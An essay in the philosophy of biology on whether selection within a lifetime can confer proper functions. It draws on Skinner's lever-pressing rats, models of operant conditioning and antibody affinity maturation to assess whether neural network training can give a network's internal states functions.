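# Selection within a lifetime and the functions of trained networks: the generalized selected-effects theory

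## Proper functions, and the objection that training is too short to create them

In the philosophy of biology, the proper function of a trait is what the trait is supposed to do, rather than anything else it happens to do. A heart's proper function is to pump blood, and the beating sound it makes is a by-product. A widely held theory explains this difference by the heart's history. Hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce, while the sound did not contribute. The usual example of this kind of history is natural selection over many generations. Philosophers have since extended the idea to selection within one lifetime, such as trial-and-error learning, and Justin Garson's *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter* (2019) develops a general theory that covers both.

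The extension is relevant to artificial neural networks, which acquire their abilities through training. Several philosophers hold that training gives a network's inner states proper functions, much as evolution gave one to the heart. A natural objection is that training is too short to create real functions, since a training run lasts weeks or months while hearts have a history of hundreds of millions of years. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what functions are and what kind of history they need.

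### What a theory of function has to explain

Traits do many things that are not their functions. Noses hold up glasses, and zebra stripes entertain safari guests. So the definition biologists often give when Garson asks them for one, that a trait's function is just what it does, cannot be right. Biologists have proposed several functions for zebra stripes, including cooling the animal and drawing the herd together. Darwin had already dismissed the popular idea of camouflage, because stripes give no protection on open plains. The biologist Tim Caro argues that the stripes deter biting flies, in particular tsetse flies, which carry the parasite that causes sleeping sickness and tend to avoid striped surfaces. His answer has become a stock example among philosophers, though the question is still controversial. No biologist proposes that the stripes' function is to entertain tourists, and a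 theory of function should explain why it isn't. Philosophers call this the distinction between function and accident. An accident can still be useful, as when a nose holds up glasses.

Function statements also explain things. Someone who says that zebras' stripes have the function of deterring flies is normally explaining why zebras have stripes. This seems odd, because deterring flies is an effect of having stripes, and effects come after their causes. Kingsbury (2023), in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*, remarks that such explanations look at first like backwards causation and then like creationism. A can-opener's function can explain why it exists because somebody wanted to open cans before the tool was made. But nobody designed the heart, so a theory of function needs another way for an effect to help explain the thing that has it.

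A trait can fail to perform its function and still have it. A stomach that has shut down after a drug overdose cannot digest food, but digesting food is still its function, which is why a doctor would say that something is wrong with it. Most sperm never get near an egg, yet their function is to fertilise eggs. In a 2024 article, Garson calls functions "normative" only in the sense that such failure is possible, not in any moral sense.

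*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) argues that every theory that looks only at what a thing can do now has trouble explaining how the thing can fail to perform its function. Robert Cummins, for example, proposed in 1975 that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of a larger system. This describes well how scientists take a system apart to explain it. But it implies that clouds arguably have the function of making rain, since they do so within the water cycle, and that a heart too diseased to pump no longer has the function of pumping. Defining a function as what things of a kind typically do does not solve the problem, because a typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate. Nor is it enough for a defective item to resemble the working ones, since a piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being even a defective oar.

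### The traditional selected-effects theory

In 1973, Larry Wright became the first philosopher to defend in detail a definition of function in terms of a thing's origin. Under his formula, the function of X is Z if and only if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reproduces this formula from a 1976 book.

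The second condition makes the explanatory role of functions part of the definition. The first condition has trouble accounting for failure, since a heart that cannot pump does not have pumping among its results. The second is too loose. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current through, and the current keeps his grip in place, so by the formula his grip has the function of letting electricity run through him. Wright later conceded the point and added that the effect has to be a benefit of some kind.

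Ruth Millikan, in a 1984 book, and Karen Neander, in a 1991 paper, replaced Wright's loose "because" with a history of selection. The resulting traditional selected-effects theory holds that a trait's function is the past effect for which selection favoured it, and that selection requires copying or reproduction. Millikan denies that her account overlaps with Wright's at all. Wright held that "X is there because it does Z" does not reduce to a claim about what things like X did in the past, and her definition is such a claim.

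That definition fills two chapters of the 1984 book, but she later summarized it roughly. An item has a proper function F if it meets two conditions. It must be a reproduction (such as a copy, or a copy of a copy) of earlier items that performed F partly because of the properties it reproduces from them, and it must exist because they performed F. Neander's version is narrower, and she made it for physiology. A bodily part's function is what parts of that type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on genes, through relatives as well as offspring) and led natural selection to favour the genotype behind the part.

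Some ancestors of today's zebras had stripes and some did not. If Caro is right, flies troubled the striped animals less, so those animals left more offspring, which inherited the stripes. According to the theory, deterring flies is a function of the stripes because it contributed to this history, while entertaining tourists is an accident because it did not. This also resolves the puzzle about explanation, since a living zebra's stripes are explained by an effect that its ancestors' stripes had long before it was born. Garson adds that such a history is only part of the explanation, and that it explains why the trait occurs in the population at some frequency above zero. The trait need not be common. About 1 percent of male ruffs, a species of bird, mimic females, and their unusual features still have functions.

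The theory distinguishes having a function from being able to perform it, which a theory based on present abilities does not. Whether a heart has the function of pumping depends on its history, so a heart that can no longer pump because of disease still has that function.

Copying explains how a trait can have a function it has never performed. A heart so malformed that it has never pumped has done nothing that could explain its own presence, so its function has to come from what other hearts did. Inheritance connects it with those hearts and not with any others. Neander and Rosenberg trace the lineage to which a trait belongs, then cut the lineage wherever selection for a given effect starts or stops. A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that selection once favoured for flight, but they belong to a later part of the lineage, so flying is no longer their function. Requiring copying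 also excludes things that merely outlast their neighbours, such as hard rocks on a beach. But Garson considers the requirement arbitrary, and his generalized theory counts retention as well as copying.

For Millikan, words and customs can be copied as well as genes. An item has a direct proper function through its own lineage. An item that is not a copy of anything can still have a derived proper function, which it inherits from the device that made it, if that device produced it in performing its own proper function. A can-opener built on a wholly new principle can therefore have a function, even though it has no ancestors and may not work.

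Millikan imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of a living person that forms by accident from randomly moving matter. By her definition, the double's heart does not have the function of circulating blood and its eyes are not for seeing, which not everyone will accept. Other philosophers had objected that William Harvey announced the function of the heart without knowing anything about natural selection, so selection could hardly be part of what "function" means. Millikan replies to both objections that she is offering a theoretical definition, like a chemist's definition of water as H2O, and not analysing what people have in mind when they use the word. People recognised water before there was any chemistry, and a liquid could pass for water without being water.

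One may doubt the answer, but the position is consistent. It implies that a network does not have a proper function merely because it does its job well, even superbly. Whether it has one depends on how it came to do the job well.

### Training, and why it matters whether it confers functions

An artificial neural network computes an output from an input using a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. These usually start with random values, and the outputs are useless at first. During training, the network receives an input and produces an output, and an error measure, also called the loss, measures how far that output is from the right one. Gradient descent then calculates which direction of small change in each weight would lower the error, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a language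 model receives the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* up to "unhappy in its own" and learns to assign a higher probability to "way". This cycle repeats with other examples, usually a small batch at a time. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, describes training as fitting a function to a given set of input-output pairs. Many language models go through a second phase, in which people or other models rate their answers and training makes the better-rated kinds of answer more probable.

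It matters whether training confers proper functions because some philosophers use functions to explain other things, above all representation. According to a family of theories called teleosemantics, an inner state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. For example, a certain activity in a frog's brain represents flies because, in ancestral frogs, it carried information about flies and helped the frogs reproduce. The approach is attractive because it allows for error. When a bird mistakes a crocodile for a log, something in its brain is failing to do what it is supposed to do. Millikan treats purposes and intentions similarly, so for her a creature's goals also depend on functions. If training confers functions, a network might have representations and goals in the same sense that an animal does.

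Goldstein and Levinstein accept the first half of this for language models. They regard training as a form of artificial selection in which weight configurations that reduce error tend to stay, as traits that raise fitness do. On their view, a configuration's function is its role in reducing the loss. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) are more guarded in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They write that it is widely accepted that large models go through something like learning, but "less clear" that they go through the relevant kind of selection.

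*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, avoids the question by proposing that a network's components get their functions from the purposes for which people design, deploy and use the system, even if nobody knows about the components. For example, certain minerals in Roman concrete had the function of forming the structures that make it durable in seawater, although no Roman knew of them. If that is correct, a network could have functions even if its training conferred none, and the length of training would not matter. But such functions depend on human intentions, so a philosopher who hopes to explain all representation in terms of functions, including human intentions, cannot start from them. That project still depends on the network's history.

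### What "too short" may mean

A reader who has just learned the traditional theory may easily object that training is too short to create functions, but published objections tend to concern other features of training. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) classifies the arguments that use the causal history of language models to deny them minds, and those that concern training refer to its data and objective. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) raises a worry of this kind, that a model that only ever learned to predict missing words may have no function directed at the world outside the text. That worry is about which functions training confers. The objection that training is too short would be more damaging, since it would leave the network with no functions from training at all. But this objection can mean at least four things, and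 an answer to one need not answer the rest.

In its simplest form, the objection may be about how long training takes. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) contrasts brains, which took shape over evolutionary time, with networks, which take shape on "computational timescales", but it does so as part of a puzzle about why the two end up with similar representations, not as an argument about functions. An objection based on this contrast would need the principle that a history must last a certain time before it can confer a function. Neither Millikan's definition nor Neander's specifies a duration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the selection behind mental content need not operate "over an evolutionary span of time", and cites learning and conditioning as processes that philosophers have used in this role.

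The objection may be that training contains too few rounds of selection, rather than that it takes too little time. A round is one cycle in which variants differ in success and the more successful become more common. A bacterial culture can go through dozens of generations in a day, so a short history may still contain many rounds. Garson gives this version of the objection some support when he writes that nothing in biology has a function before it has gone through "a few rounds of selection". Dong and Piccinini use this requirement against selected-effects theories. In *Rethinking Biological Functions* they describe a new mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new type of sugar. The trait seems to have a function from the first day, before selection has had any chance to act on it. *Selection is Inescapable* replies that selected-effects theory can attribute functions to new mutations.

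If some selection is necessary for a function, the next question is how much. John Matthewson has raised a closely related problem about the strength of selection. Selection for nostril hairs, which keep particles out of the airways, has been far weaker than selection for the channel that fails in cystic fibrosis, and there seems to be no natural point on the scale at which functions begin. Kingsbury answers that the natural point is zero, so any degree of selection suffices. She admits that this begins to blur the distinction between function and accident, since heart sounds would have a function if they ever made a minute contribution to somebody's survival. Her argument concerns the strength of selection and not the number of rounds, but an objector who wants a minimum number must also give a principled reason for choosing it. For networks, it is also unclear what counts as a round. It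 might be a single correction of the weights or the whole run, or perhaps nothing in training fits the description.

The last possibility leads to a different objection, that nothing in ordinary training has offspring. One network persists while its weights change, so there is no lineage of copies of the kind the traditional theory requires. A LessWrong contributor argues in *optimisation selective versus predictive* that gradient descent also lacks a pool of candidates and real competition, while allowing that "with a squint" it and natural selection are the same. If the lack of copies disqualifies training, making it longer would not help. The traditional theorist could still grant the network derived functions. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes how evolution shaped people, people shaped the training algorithm, and the algorithm shaped the network. But those functions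 would come from the purposes of the makers or the algorithm, not from the past success of the network's own states.

Finally, the objector may mean that training is quick because it does not have to search blindly. Mutations arise whether or not they will help, whereas gradient descent calculates which change will help and makes it. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this the crucial difference between training and natural selection, but they judge it irrelevant to teleosemantics, because in both cases a process of optimisation supplies a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. An objector can reply that, on the selected-effects account, a trait is present because earlier instances of it did something useful and rival variants did worse. If gradient descent computes the right correction in advance, it is not obvious that there were any rivals, or that the new weights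 are there because of anything they had already done. Training might then be closer to instruction, in which a teacher or the environment specifies the right form directly, than to selection among existing forms.

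## A rat that learns to press a lever

In trial-and-error learning, an animal tries various behaviours without being shown the right one. When one happens to bring a reward such as food, the animal repeats it more often than the rest. Psychologists call this process operant conditioning. They call the reward a reinforcer because it strengthens the behaviour that comes just before it. When a behaviour no longer brings a reward, it declines, which they call extinction.

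### How quickly the rats learned

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner described a classic version of the experiment in *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938; republished by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2016). He placed a hungry rat in a dark box with a lever, a tray and a magazine, a device that makes a noise as it drops food pellets into the tray. In preliminary sessions, the magazine released 50 to 200 pellets, and the lever had no effect. The rat learned to go to the tray as soon as it heard the noise, typically within ten repetitions. On the day of the test, Skinner connected the lever to the magazine so that each press produced a pellet. Untrained rats press a lever a few times an hour, so the sign of learning was a sharp rise in that rate.

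Skinner tested 78 rats. Three pressed only about once an hour and showed no learning within three hours, and he did not continue with them. Of the other 75, twenty reached nearly their maximum rate immediately after the first reward. Most of the rest sped up after one or two rewards, though less abruptly. The slowest rat needed four rewards. It first pressed the lever five minutes after its release, then again after 51½ minutes, after another 47½, and after another 25. The next six presses followed at intervals of 43, 21, 28, 10, 10 and 15 seconds.

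Skinner concluded that a single reward can bring the behaviour to practically full strength. He recognised that a rat might press a second time by chance soon after the first, in which case its new rate would be due to two rewards. But in at least a quarter of the cases, the second press followed the first as quickly as later presses followed one another. Chance would rarely produce this, since untrained rats pressed perhaps ten times an hour. The preliminary sessions also helped the rats learn quickly by making the noise of the magazine rewarding, so that a rat was rewarded at the moment it pressed as well as when it found the pellet.

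If this kind of conditioning confers functions, it does not need a long time or many rewards to do so. The experiment gives less direct evidence of selection among rival behaviors. The apparatus counted only presses, so the curves show that pressing increased but not what the rats did less of. Skinner did watch a few other rats with the box open. After a first reward, some touched the lever without pressing it and then looked in the tray. This never produced food, and the rats eventually stopped doing it.

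### Skinner's parallel with natural selection

Skinner writes in *Science and Human Behavior* that reinforcement selects or discards new forms of behaviour, much as consequences select or discard mutations (quoted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014). *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* mentions Donahoe's suggestion that Edward Thorndike may have recognised the resemblance before Skinner. Thorndike had formulated the law of effect, which says that responses with satisfying results become more likely.

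Skinner (1981), in *Selection by Consequences*, made the parallel into a general theory. He held that the same kind of causation operates on species, on the behaviour of an individual and on cultures. In each case variants arise, and their consequences determine which continue. Natural selection made operant conditioning possible by making animals susceptible to certain rewards and by giving them a supply of behaviour that no particular stimulus triggers, which provides the variation. Conditioning is the only one of the three processes fast enough to watch from moment to moment, and Skinner called it "selection in progress". He compared it to a hundred million years of natural selection compressed into a very short period.

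Skinner did not think the difference in time scale undermined the comparison with evolution. If anything, he worried that conditioning might be too slow. In a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 52* (2024), he wrote that selection cannot act until a suitable variant appears. Evolution had millions of years for this, but an animal has to build its repertoire within its lifetime. A trainer can speed up the process by shaping, which means rewarding a rough approximation of the behavior first and then requiring closer ones. A rat might get food for approaching the lever, later only for touching it, and finally only for pressing it. Skinner saw this as an observable counterpart of the sequences of simpler variations that biologists reconstruct to explain complex traits.

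Skinner himself denied that a behaviour is *for* its consequences, and anyone who wants to derive functions from this parallel has to address that view. "Only past consequences figure in selection," he wrote, and the consequences of a present act merely resemble the ones that shaped it. He offered selection as a replacement for talk of purpose. A selected-effects theorist can accept everything he says about the causes and draw the opposite conclusion, that having a purpose is having such a past. No experiment on rats could settle this disagreement, because both sides predict the same behaviour.

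### The philosophers who took learning to confer functions

Some philosophers had drawn that conclusion, or come close to it, before 1981. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) cites William Wimsatt's 1972 paper on function statements as an early example. Wimsatt treated selection as central to purposeful activity both in biology and outside it, which makes trial-and-error learning a natural place to look for functions.

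Millikan reached the same result in 1984 through her own definition of a proper function, which requires copying. According to Garson, she thinks an animal copies one performance of a behaviour from another much as one stretch of DNA is copied from another. If so, a rat's lever presses form a lineage in which later presses exist because earlier ones produced food, so their function is to produce food.

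In a 1984 paper and a 1987 book, David Papineau focused more on beliefs. Evolution cannot have selected a tendency to form beliefs about traffic lights, so teleosemantics needs a more recent source for the functions of such beliefs. Papineau proposed that learning is a selection process. In his example, a child gets encouragement whenever a certain belief leads him to say "blue" while pointing at something blue. The tendency to form that belief in front of blue things becomes fixed, and the tendency to form beliefs that make him say "red" in front of them disappears.

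Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives learning a slightly different role. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at things as it explores and finds that the red pellets are palatable. A causal connection then forms between the visual state and pecking, partly *because* the state correlates with red pellets. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited the state to control movement because of what it indicates, and from then on the state represents red pellets.

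Skinner's preliminary sessions fit this description well. Some auditory state in the rat correlated with the noise of the magazine, and therefore with a pellet in the tray. Going to the tray at other times brought no food. Within about ten repetitions, that state was causing the rat to go to the tray because of its correlation with the pellet.

Garson complains that Dretske never clearly defined recruitment or said what in the brain might carry it out. Daniel Dennett asked why learning has to establish the connection, when evolution or a designer could establish the same one. One answer is that thermostats would otherwise count as agents, but Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying and thinks there is more to say. Dennett's question is a much bigger problem for Dretske's account of agency than for a selected-effects theory of function, which allows both evolution and learning to confer functions.

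### What a press is for, and how it can fail

Garson argues that natural selection confers functions because it accounts for the distinction between function and accident, the explanatory role of functions, and the possibility of failure. If trial-and-error learning accounts for them too, there is no good reason to treat it differently. This argument does not depend on learning being similar enough to natural selection.

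Skinner's apparatus provides a test of the difference between function and accident. Every press of the lever also moved a pen on a recording device outside the box. The presses moved the pen more reliably than they produced food, since the pen still moved when Skinner disconnected the food magazine. But moving the pen never made a rat press again, whereas producing food did. The selected-effects theory therefore counts producing food as a function of the press and moving the pen as an accident, which seems right.

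Pressing the lever can have the function of making the magazine sound and thereby of leading the rat to food, just as a heart can have the function of pumping blood and thereby of delivering oxygen. Even if the noise was the immediate reward for pressing, it was rewarding only because pellets had followed it.

The explanatory part works as it did for the zebra's stripes. The rat keeps pressing the lever because earlier presses produced food.

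Skinner disconnected the food magazine for four rats that had each received about 100 rewards. They kept pressing, rapidly at first, but got no food. Each press still had the function of producing food, because the success of earlier presses explains why it happened. Like a sperm that never reaches an egg, each press failed to perform its function, but nothing was wrong with the rats. A malfunction in the ordinary sense would require a fault in the animal, such as nerve damage that left a trained rat able to reach for the lever but not to push it down. Its movement would still be supposed to produce food, but could no longer do so.

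The four rats' rate of pressing fell in waves and was low by the end of an hour. A theorist could treat this as the end of selection for pressing, just as selection for flight ended in the case of the penguin's flippers. It would be hard to say exactly when pressing lost its function, but the same is true of the flippers.

### Copies of a press, or one lasting disposition

All this assumes that selection can act on pressing. In a 2008 paper on learning and selection, Kingsbury argued that anyone who calls a process selection has to specify what reproduces in it and forms a lineage. She proposed that one thing is a copy or descendant of another only if they share some properties, the earlier one causes the later one to exist, and the later one would lack some of the shared properties if the earlier one had lacked them. She did not think these conditions were enough. For example, last week's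 food may give somebody the energy to find similar food this week, but this week's food is not a copy of last week's.

A rat's presses plausibly meet her first two conditions. They resemble each other, and without the first rewarded press the rat would probably have gone on pressing only a few times an hour. It is harder to say whether later presses get their form from earlier ones, for example whether a rat that first pressed with its left paw would have kept using that paw. Skinner could not tell, because he recorded only the times of the presses and counted any movement that pushed the lever down, even when a rat lost its balance and fell against it. But he listed such falls among the reasons a reward sometimes had little immediate effect. That makes sense only if a reward strengthens the particular movement that came before it, in which case later presses do get at least some of their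 form from earlier ones.

However, the reward changes something in the rat, and this lasting change produces all the later presses, so one press does not produce the next as a dividing cell produces new cells. Kingsbury compares the presses to red blood cells, which are not descendants of one another just because the same bone marrow made them. She adds that this comparison might fail, because hearts are the standard example of things that belong to a lineage, even though a mother's heart does not directly make her child's heart. Without a stricter definition of copying, she allows that operant conditioning may well be a selection process.

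Garson suggests that trial and error is better described as the retention of one behavioural disposition over another. In Skinner's words, reinforced behaviour is "transmitted" only in that it remains part of the individual's repertoire. This seems the more natural description, because the state behind a rat's pressing stays in the rat, whereas a mother's heart is linked to her child's by genes that the body copies. One of Skinner's results also supports it. He returned a rat to the working box about two days after its pressing had died down. It had neither pressed the lever nor been rewarded in between, yet it began pressing at many times the rate at which it had ended the earlier session. Something in the rat must have lasted through the gap. The result is not decisive, though, because a defender of copying could answer that seeds also lie dormant between generations.

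The function is to produce food on either description. But if a single disposition merely persists, the traditional theory cannot give it a direct proper function. Millikan could still give it a function derived from the evolved mechanism of conditioning, a solution that Roloff defends against Garson in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. On Garson's generalized theory, retention is enough, so the function need not be derived from that mechanism.

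### A model in which behaviours reproduce

Jack McDowell, a psychologist at Emory University, has built a computer model in which behaviours are literally copied. The simulated animal has a population of potential behaviours, usually a hundred, each a string of ten binary digits. At every step the program performs one of them at random. If that behaviour earns a reward, the program favours parents that resemble it; otherwise it chooses parents at random. It then combines the digits of two parents to make each offspring, changes a few digits at random, and replaces the old population with the new one. Each step is therefore a generation, and rewarded kinds of behaviour spread through the population as successful genes do.

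Psychologists can compare the model with animals by means of the matching law, which describes how animals divide their time between two sources of reward. In its general form it states that

B₁/B₂ = b(R₁/R₂)ᵃ

where B₁ and B₂ are the rates of the two behaviours and R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which they earn rewards. The number b measures a bias towards one option, and a measures how closely preference follows the rewards. If both equal 1, an animal that gets three quarters of its rewards from one lever makes three quarters of its presses there. Real animals usually have a value of a somewhat below 1.

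According to Emory University's *McDowell's Lab*, the model conforms to all the empirically valid equations of matching theory, and its estimated parameters resemble those from live animals. This agreement is impressive because nobody wrote the equations into the model's rules. In *Computational Model of Selection by Consequences*, Kulubekova tested the model against finer patterns from pigeon experiments, including how preferences adjust when rewards change rapidly. She found strong support for the view that adaptive behaviour arises by selection.

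An extension of McDowell's model to chains of behaviour did not match the results of a 1987 experiment that put a delay before the reward. The thesis *Approximating McDowell’s Evolutionary Theory of Behavior Dynamics with Stochastic Neural Networks* lists other gaps, including how animals generalize from one signal to similar ones, how they organise behaviour into hierarchies, and whether the model is biologically plausible. It also found that a neural network behaved much like McDowell's model once the network received a little reinforcement at every step, whatever it did. Since a different mechanism can give similar results, the match with animal data shows only that reproduction among behaviours could produce what animals do, not that anything in a rat reproduces.

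### Learning without trial and error

Kingsbury also objects that much learning does not involve trial and error. She accepts that a pigeon may learn to peck a button through something like selection, but doubts that people acquire most of their beliefs this way. Someone who reads in a reliable book that Paris is the capital of France usually just comes to believe it. They need not have considered Madrid or London first, so there may be no variants to select among. Often there is no reward either, since people learn many things that are of no immediate use to them.

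She is equally sceptical of Papineau's example of the child who learns to say "blue". Infants can distinguish colours at four months, long before anyone could reward them for naming colours correctly. Encouragement might still teach them the word, but children learn the vocabulary of their first language well without such feedback.

Even a case that Kingsbury sets up to look as much like selection as possible causes difficulties. A gardener tests several hypotheses about how to grow tomatoes, drops those that fail and modifies those that do fairly well, until one works. The failed hypotheses have no successors, and neither does the winning one, because it stops changing once the gardener believes it. It has survived without reproducing, which on Kingsbury's definition is not the kind of success that selection requires.

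Garson replies that he never claimed trial and error was the only way to acquire new behaviours, or the most important one. An animal can also learn by imitating another, with no selection taking place. He uses trial and error to show that functions can arise outside natural selection, and one good case is enough to show this. Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, deny that a function requires reproduction, so the tomato case, in which the winner merely persists, is not a problem for their view.

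This answer works well for a theory of function but less well for Papineau's original project, which had to account for the functions of beliefs however people acquire them. Garson and Papineau concede that selection within a lifetime does not explain the functions produced by a simpler kind of learning. When a dog hears a bell before each meal and comes to expect food at the sound, the connection in its brain grows stronger because the two events occur together, not because the connection has had any useful effect. They conclude that the connection gets its function from the evolved learning mechanism.

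## Antibodies that multiply within days of an infection

B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, certainly have descendants, whereas it is debatable whether a lever press can. An antibody is a protein that binds to a particular foreign substance, called its antigen, and so helps the body block or destroy whatever carries that substance. Until the 1960s, immunologists disagreed about how an antibody comes to fit its antigen. Some thought that the antigen instructs the body by shaping the antibody, and others thought that it selects an antibody the body has already made.

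### The antigen as a mould or as a selector

Karl Landsteiner had found that animals make antibodies even against synthetic chemicals that none of their ancestors could have met. It seemed implausible that an animal kept a matching antibody ready for every such substance. Template theories avoided this problem by proposing that the antigen supplies the antibody's shape. In Linus Pauling's 1940 version, all antibodies consist of the same chains of amino acids, and a chain gets its particular shape by folding against the antigen.

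In 1955, Niels Jerne proposed instead that the blood already contains small numbers of antibodies of a great many shapes. An antigen binds whichever ones happen to fit and carries them to cells that make more of the same kind. But nobody knew of a way for a cell to copy a protein it had taken in. Macfarlane Burnet removed this difficulty in 1957 by supposing that selection acts on cells. Each cell makes only one kind of antibody and displays it on its surface. When an antigen binds to that antibody, the cell multiplies into a clone of cells that all make the same antibody. David Talmage published a similar idea that year. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, write that the key difference from instruction is that under selection, the solutions exist before any contact with the problem.

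Gustav Nossal and Joshua Lederberg immunised rats against two strains of bacteria in 1958 and tested single cells from the rats' lymph nodes. Some cells made antibodies against one strain or the other, but none made both. Burnet's theory predicted this, though a defender of templates could say that each cell had happened to take up only one antigen. Edgar Haber's 1964 experiment was much harder to reconcile with Pauling's theory. Haber completely unfolded antibody fragments and let them refold with no antigen present, and they recovered much of their ability to bind it. So an antibody's shape depends on the order of amino acids in its chain, which genes determine, and not on a mould.

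In 1969, Gordon Ada and Pauline Byrt tested whether matching cells exist before an antigen arrives or whether the antigen causes a cell to make the right sequence. They exposed cells from unimmunised mice to a bacterial protein so radioactive that it would kill any cell that bound much of it. The surviving cells could no longer respond to that protein, but they still responded to a different one. The cells that would have responded must therefore have carried matching receptors before they met the antigen.

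### From one matching cell to a clone

A developing B cell assembles its antibody genes by joining segments of up to three types, called V, D and J, rather than inheriting a complete gene for every antibody (Li and Dai, 2023, *Mesoscale sequence feature modulates AID activity in antibody diversification*). Each type has several versions. Chance largely determines which versions a cell joins and the small losses and additions of DNA at the joints. As a result, one animal's B cells carry an enormous variety of antibodies before any infection. Each cell displays copies of its own antibody on its surface as receptors.

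When an antigen enters the body, it binds to the few cells whose receptors happen to fit. Those cells multiply, usually with help from T cells, another kind of white blood cell. Joining the gene segments permanently changed each original cell's DNA, so its descendants inherit the assembled genes. Some descendants release large quantities of antibodies, while others survive as memory cells, which speed up the response to a second infection.

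Many of the multiplying cells gather in germinal centres, temporary clusters of B cells in the lymph nodes and similar organs. *System-Level Scenarios for the Elucidation of T Cell-Mediated Germinal Center B Cell Differentiation* estimates that, for certain antigens, about three clones start a germinal centre and grow to about 1,500 cells by around day 7, which takes roughly nine doublings. The cells divide every 6 to 12 hours, faster than almost any other cells in a mammal.

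### Mutation and competition in germinal centres

Randomly generated receptors often bind only moderately well. In the germinal centre, B cells develop receptors that bind more strongly, a process called affinity maturation. *A paradigm shift in simulating affinity maturation to elicit broadly neutralizing antibodies* describes two zones. In the dark zone, B cells divide and acquire mutations in their antibody genes, and those whose receptors no longer work die. The rest move to the light zone, where other cells hold antigen on their surfaces. A B cell with a better-fitting receptor collects more antigen and displays more fragments of it to T cells.

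There are not enough T cells to help every B cell, so the B cells compete for them. The amount of help a B cell gets determines how much it divides, and a cell that gets none dies, according to *Modeling the Synergetic Dynamics of B cells and TFH cells*. The surviving cells either return to the dark zone to divide and mutate again, or leave the germinal centre to release antibodies or become memory cells.

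The antibody genes mutate at about one base (letter of DNA) per thousand in each cell generation. *Immunoglobulins or Antibodies* puts this at roughly a million times the rate of spontaneous mutation in other cells. The variable parts of the two antibody genes, which determine what the antibody binds, total about 700 bases, so a daughter cell should have about 0.7 new mutations on average. Pae, Schwan and colleagues (2025), in *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting*, measured 0.67 in mice.

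The B cells in that experiment divided 3.9 times on average between day 7 and day 10 after immunisation. B cells normally divide about twice on each visit to the dark zone, so this implies about two rounds of mutation and selection in three days. Extrapolating at the same pace gives eight or nine rounds by day 20.

DeWitt, Vora and colleagues (2025), in *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape*, measured what these rounds achieve. They gave mice B cells that all had the same antibody, which binds a chicken protein called IgY, and then immunised the mice with IgY. This let them compare 119 germinal centres that had started from the same antibody. They also tested nearly every possible single amino acid change to that antibody. Of 4,145 changes, 1,474 at least halved either the strength of binding or the amount of antibody on the cell surface. Only 149 at least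 doubled the strength of binding.

Because so many possible mutations are harmful, mutation alone should make the antibodies worse. In simulations without selection, affinity had fallen to about a fifth of its original value by day 20. In the real germinal centres, the median cell bound IgY about seven times as strongly as the original antibody by day 15 and ten times as strongly by day 20. The median had risen in 117 of the 119 germinal centres. Some helpful mutations were already spreading by day 8. In mice with a longer-lasting response, DeWitt and colleagues' method predicted that some cells bound more than 10,000 times as strongly after ten weeks. Sometimes a single amino-acid change is enough for a large gain. *Co-Stimulation of BCR and Toll-Like Receptor 7 Increases Somatic Hypermutation* mentions one that makes another mouse antibody bind ten times as strongly.

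DeWitt and colleagues also provide good evidence that the antigen does not direct the mutations. They bred mice with a disabled copy of a gene for an antibody that binds IgY. The copy still mutated but could not make a working antibody, so selection for binding could not act on it. They infected these mice with a malaria parasite instead of immunising them with IgY. The pattern of mutations in the disabled gene still predicted which changes would be common in the germinal centres that responded to IgY, and was a much better predictor than the benefit of each change. Under 2 percent of cells had any of the 64 changes that would have substantially improved binding but required more than one mutation in the same three-letter unit of DNA. If the antigen directed the mutations, one would expect useful changes to appear even when they were unlikely to arise by chance.

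Selection in the germinal centre is also rather inaccurate. Sometimes one cell's descendants take over almost an entire germinal centre within days, which is called a clonal burst. The cells that started the largest bursts were only moderately good binders, at about the 65th percentile on average. Luck evidently plays a large part in any one cell's success. But stronger binders do somewhat better on average, which is enough to raise affinity reliably over thousands of cells and several rounds.

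B cells pass on a successful antibody gene quite accurately during a clonal burst, because cells dividing in quick succession mostly skip the phase of the cell cycle in which mutations occur. They mutate again afterwards. If cells mutated at the usual rate throughout a burst of ten divisions, only about 18 of the resulting 1,024 cells would have the same variable sequence in the heavy-chain gene (one of the two antibody genes) as the cell that started the burst. Pae and colleagues found that about a third of the cells in real bursts still had that sequence.

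### New functions by the traditional standard

The traditional selected-effects theory requires copying, and antibody genes are literally copied when B cells divide. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, notes that Millikan did not apply her account to antibody selection, but that it would fit without modification. Suppose a B cell in one of DeWitt and colleagues' mice binds IgY tightly on day 20. Its antibody genes are copies of copies of earlier genes whose products bound IgY, and the cell exists partly because those products bound it. By Millikan's definition, binding IgY is a direct proper function of the cell's receptor. This function is less than three weeks old and does not depend on any ancestor of the mouse having encountered IgY.

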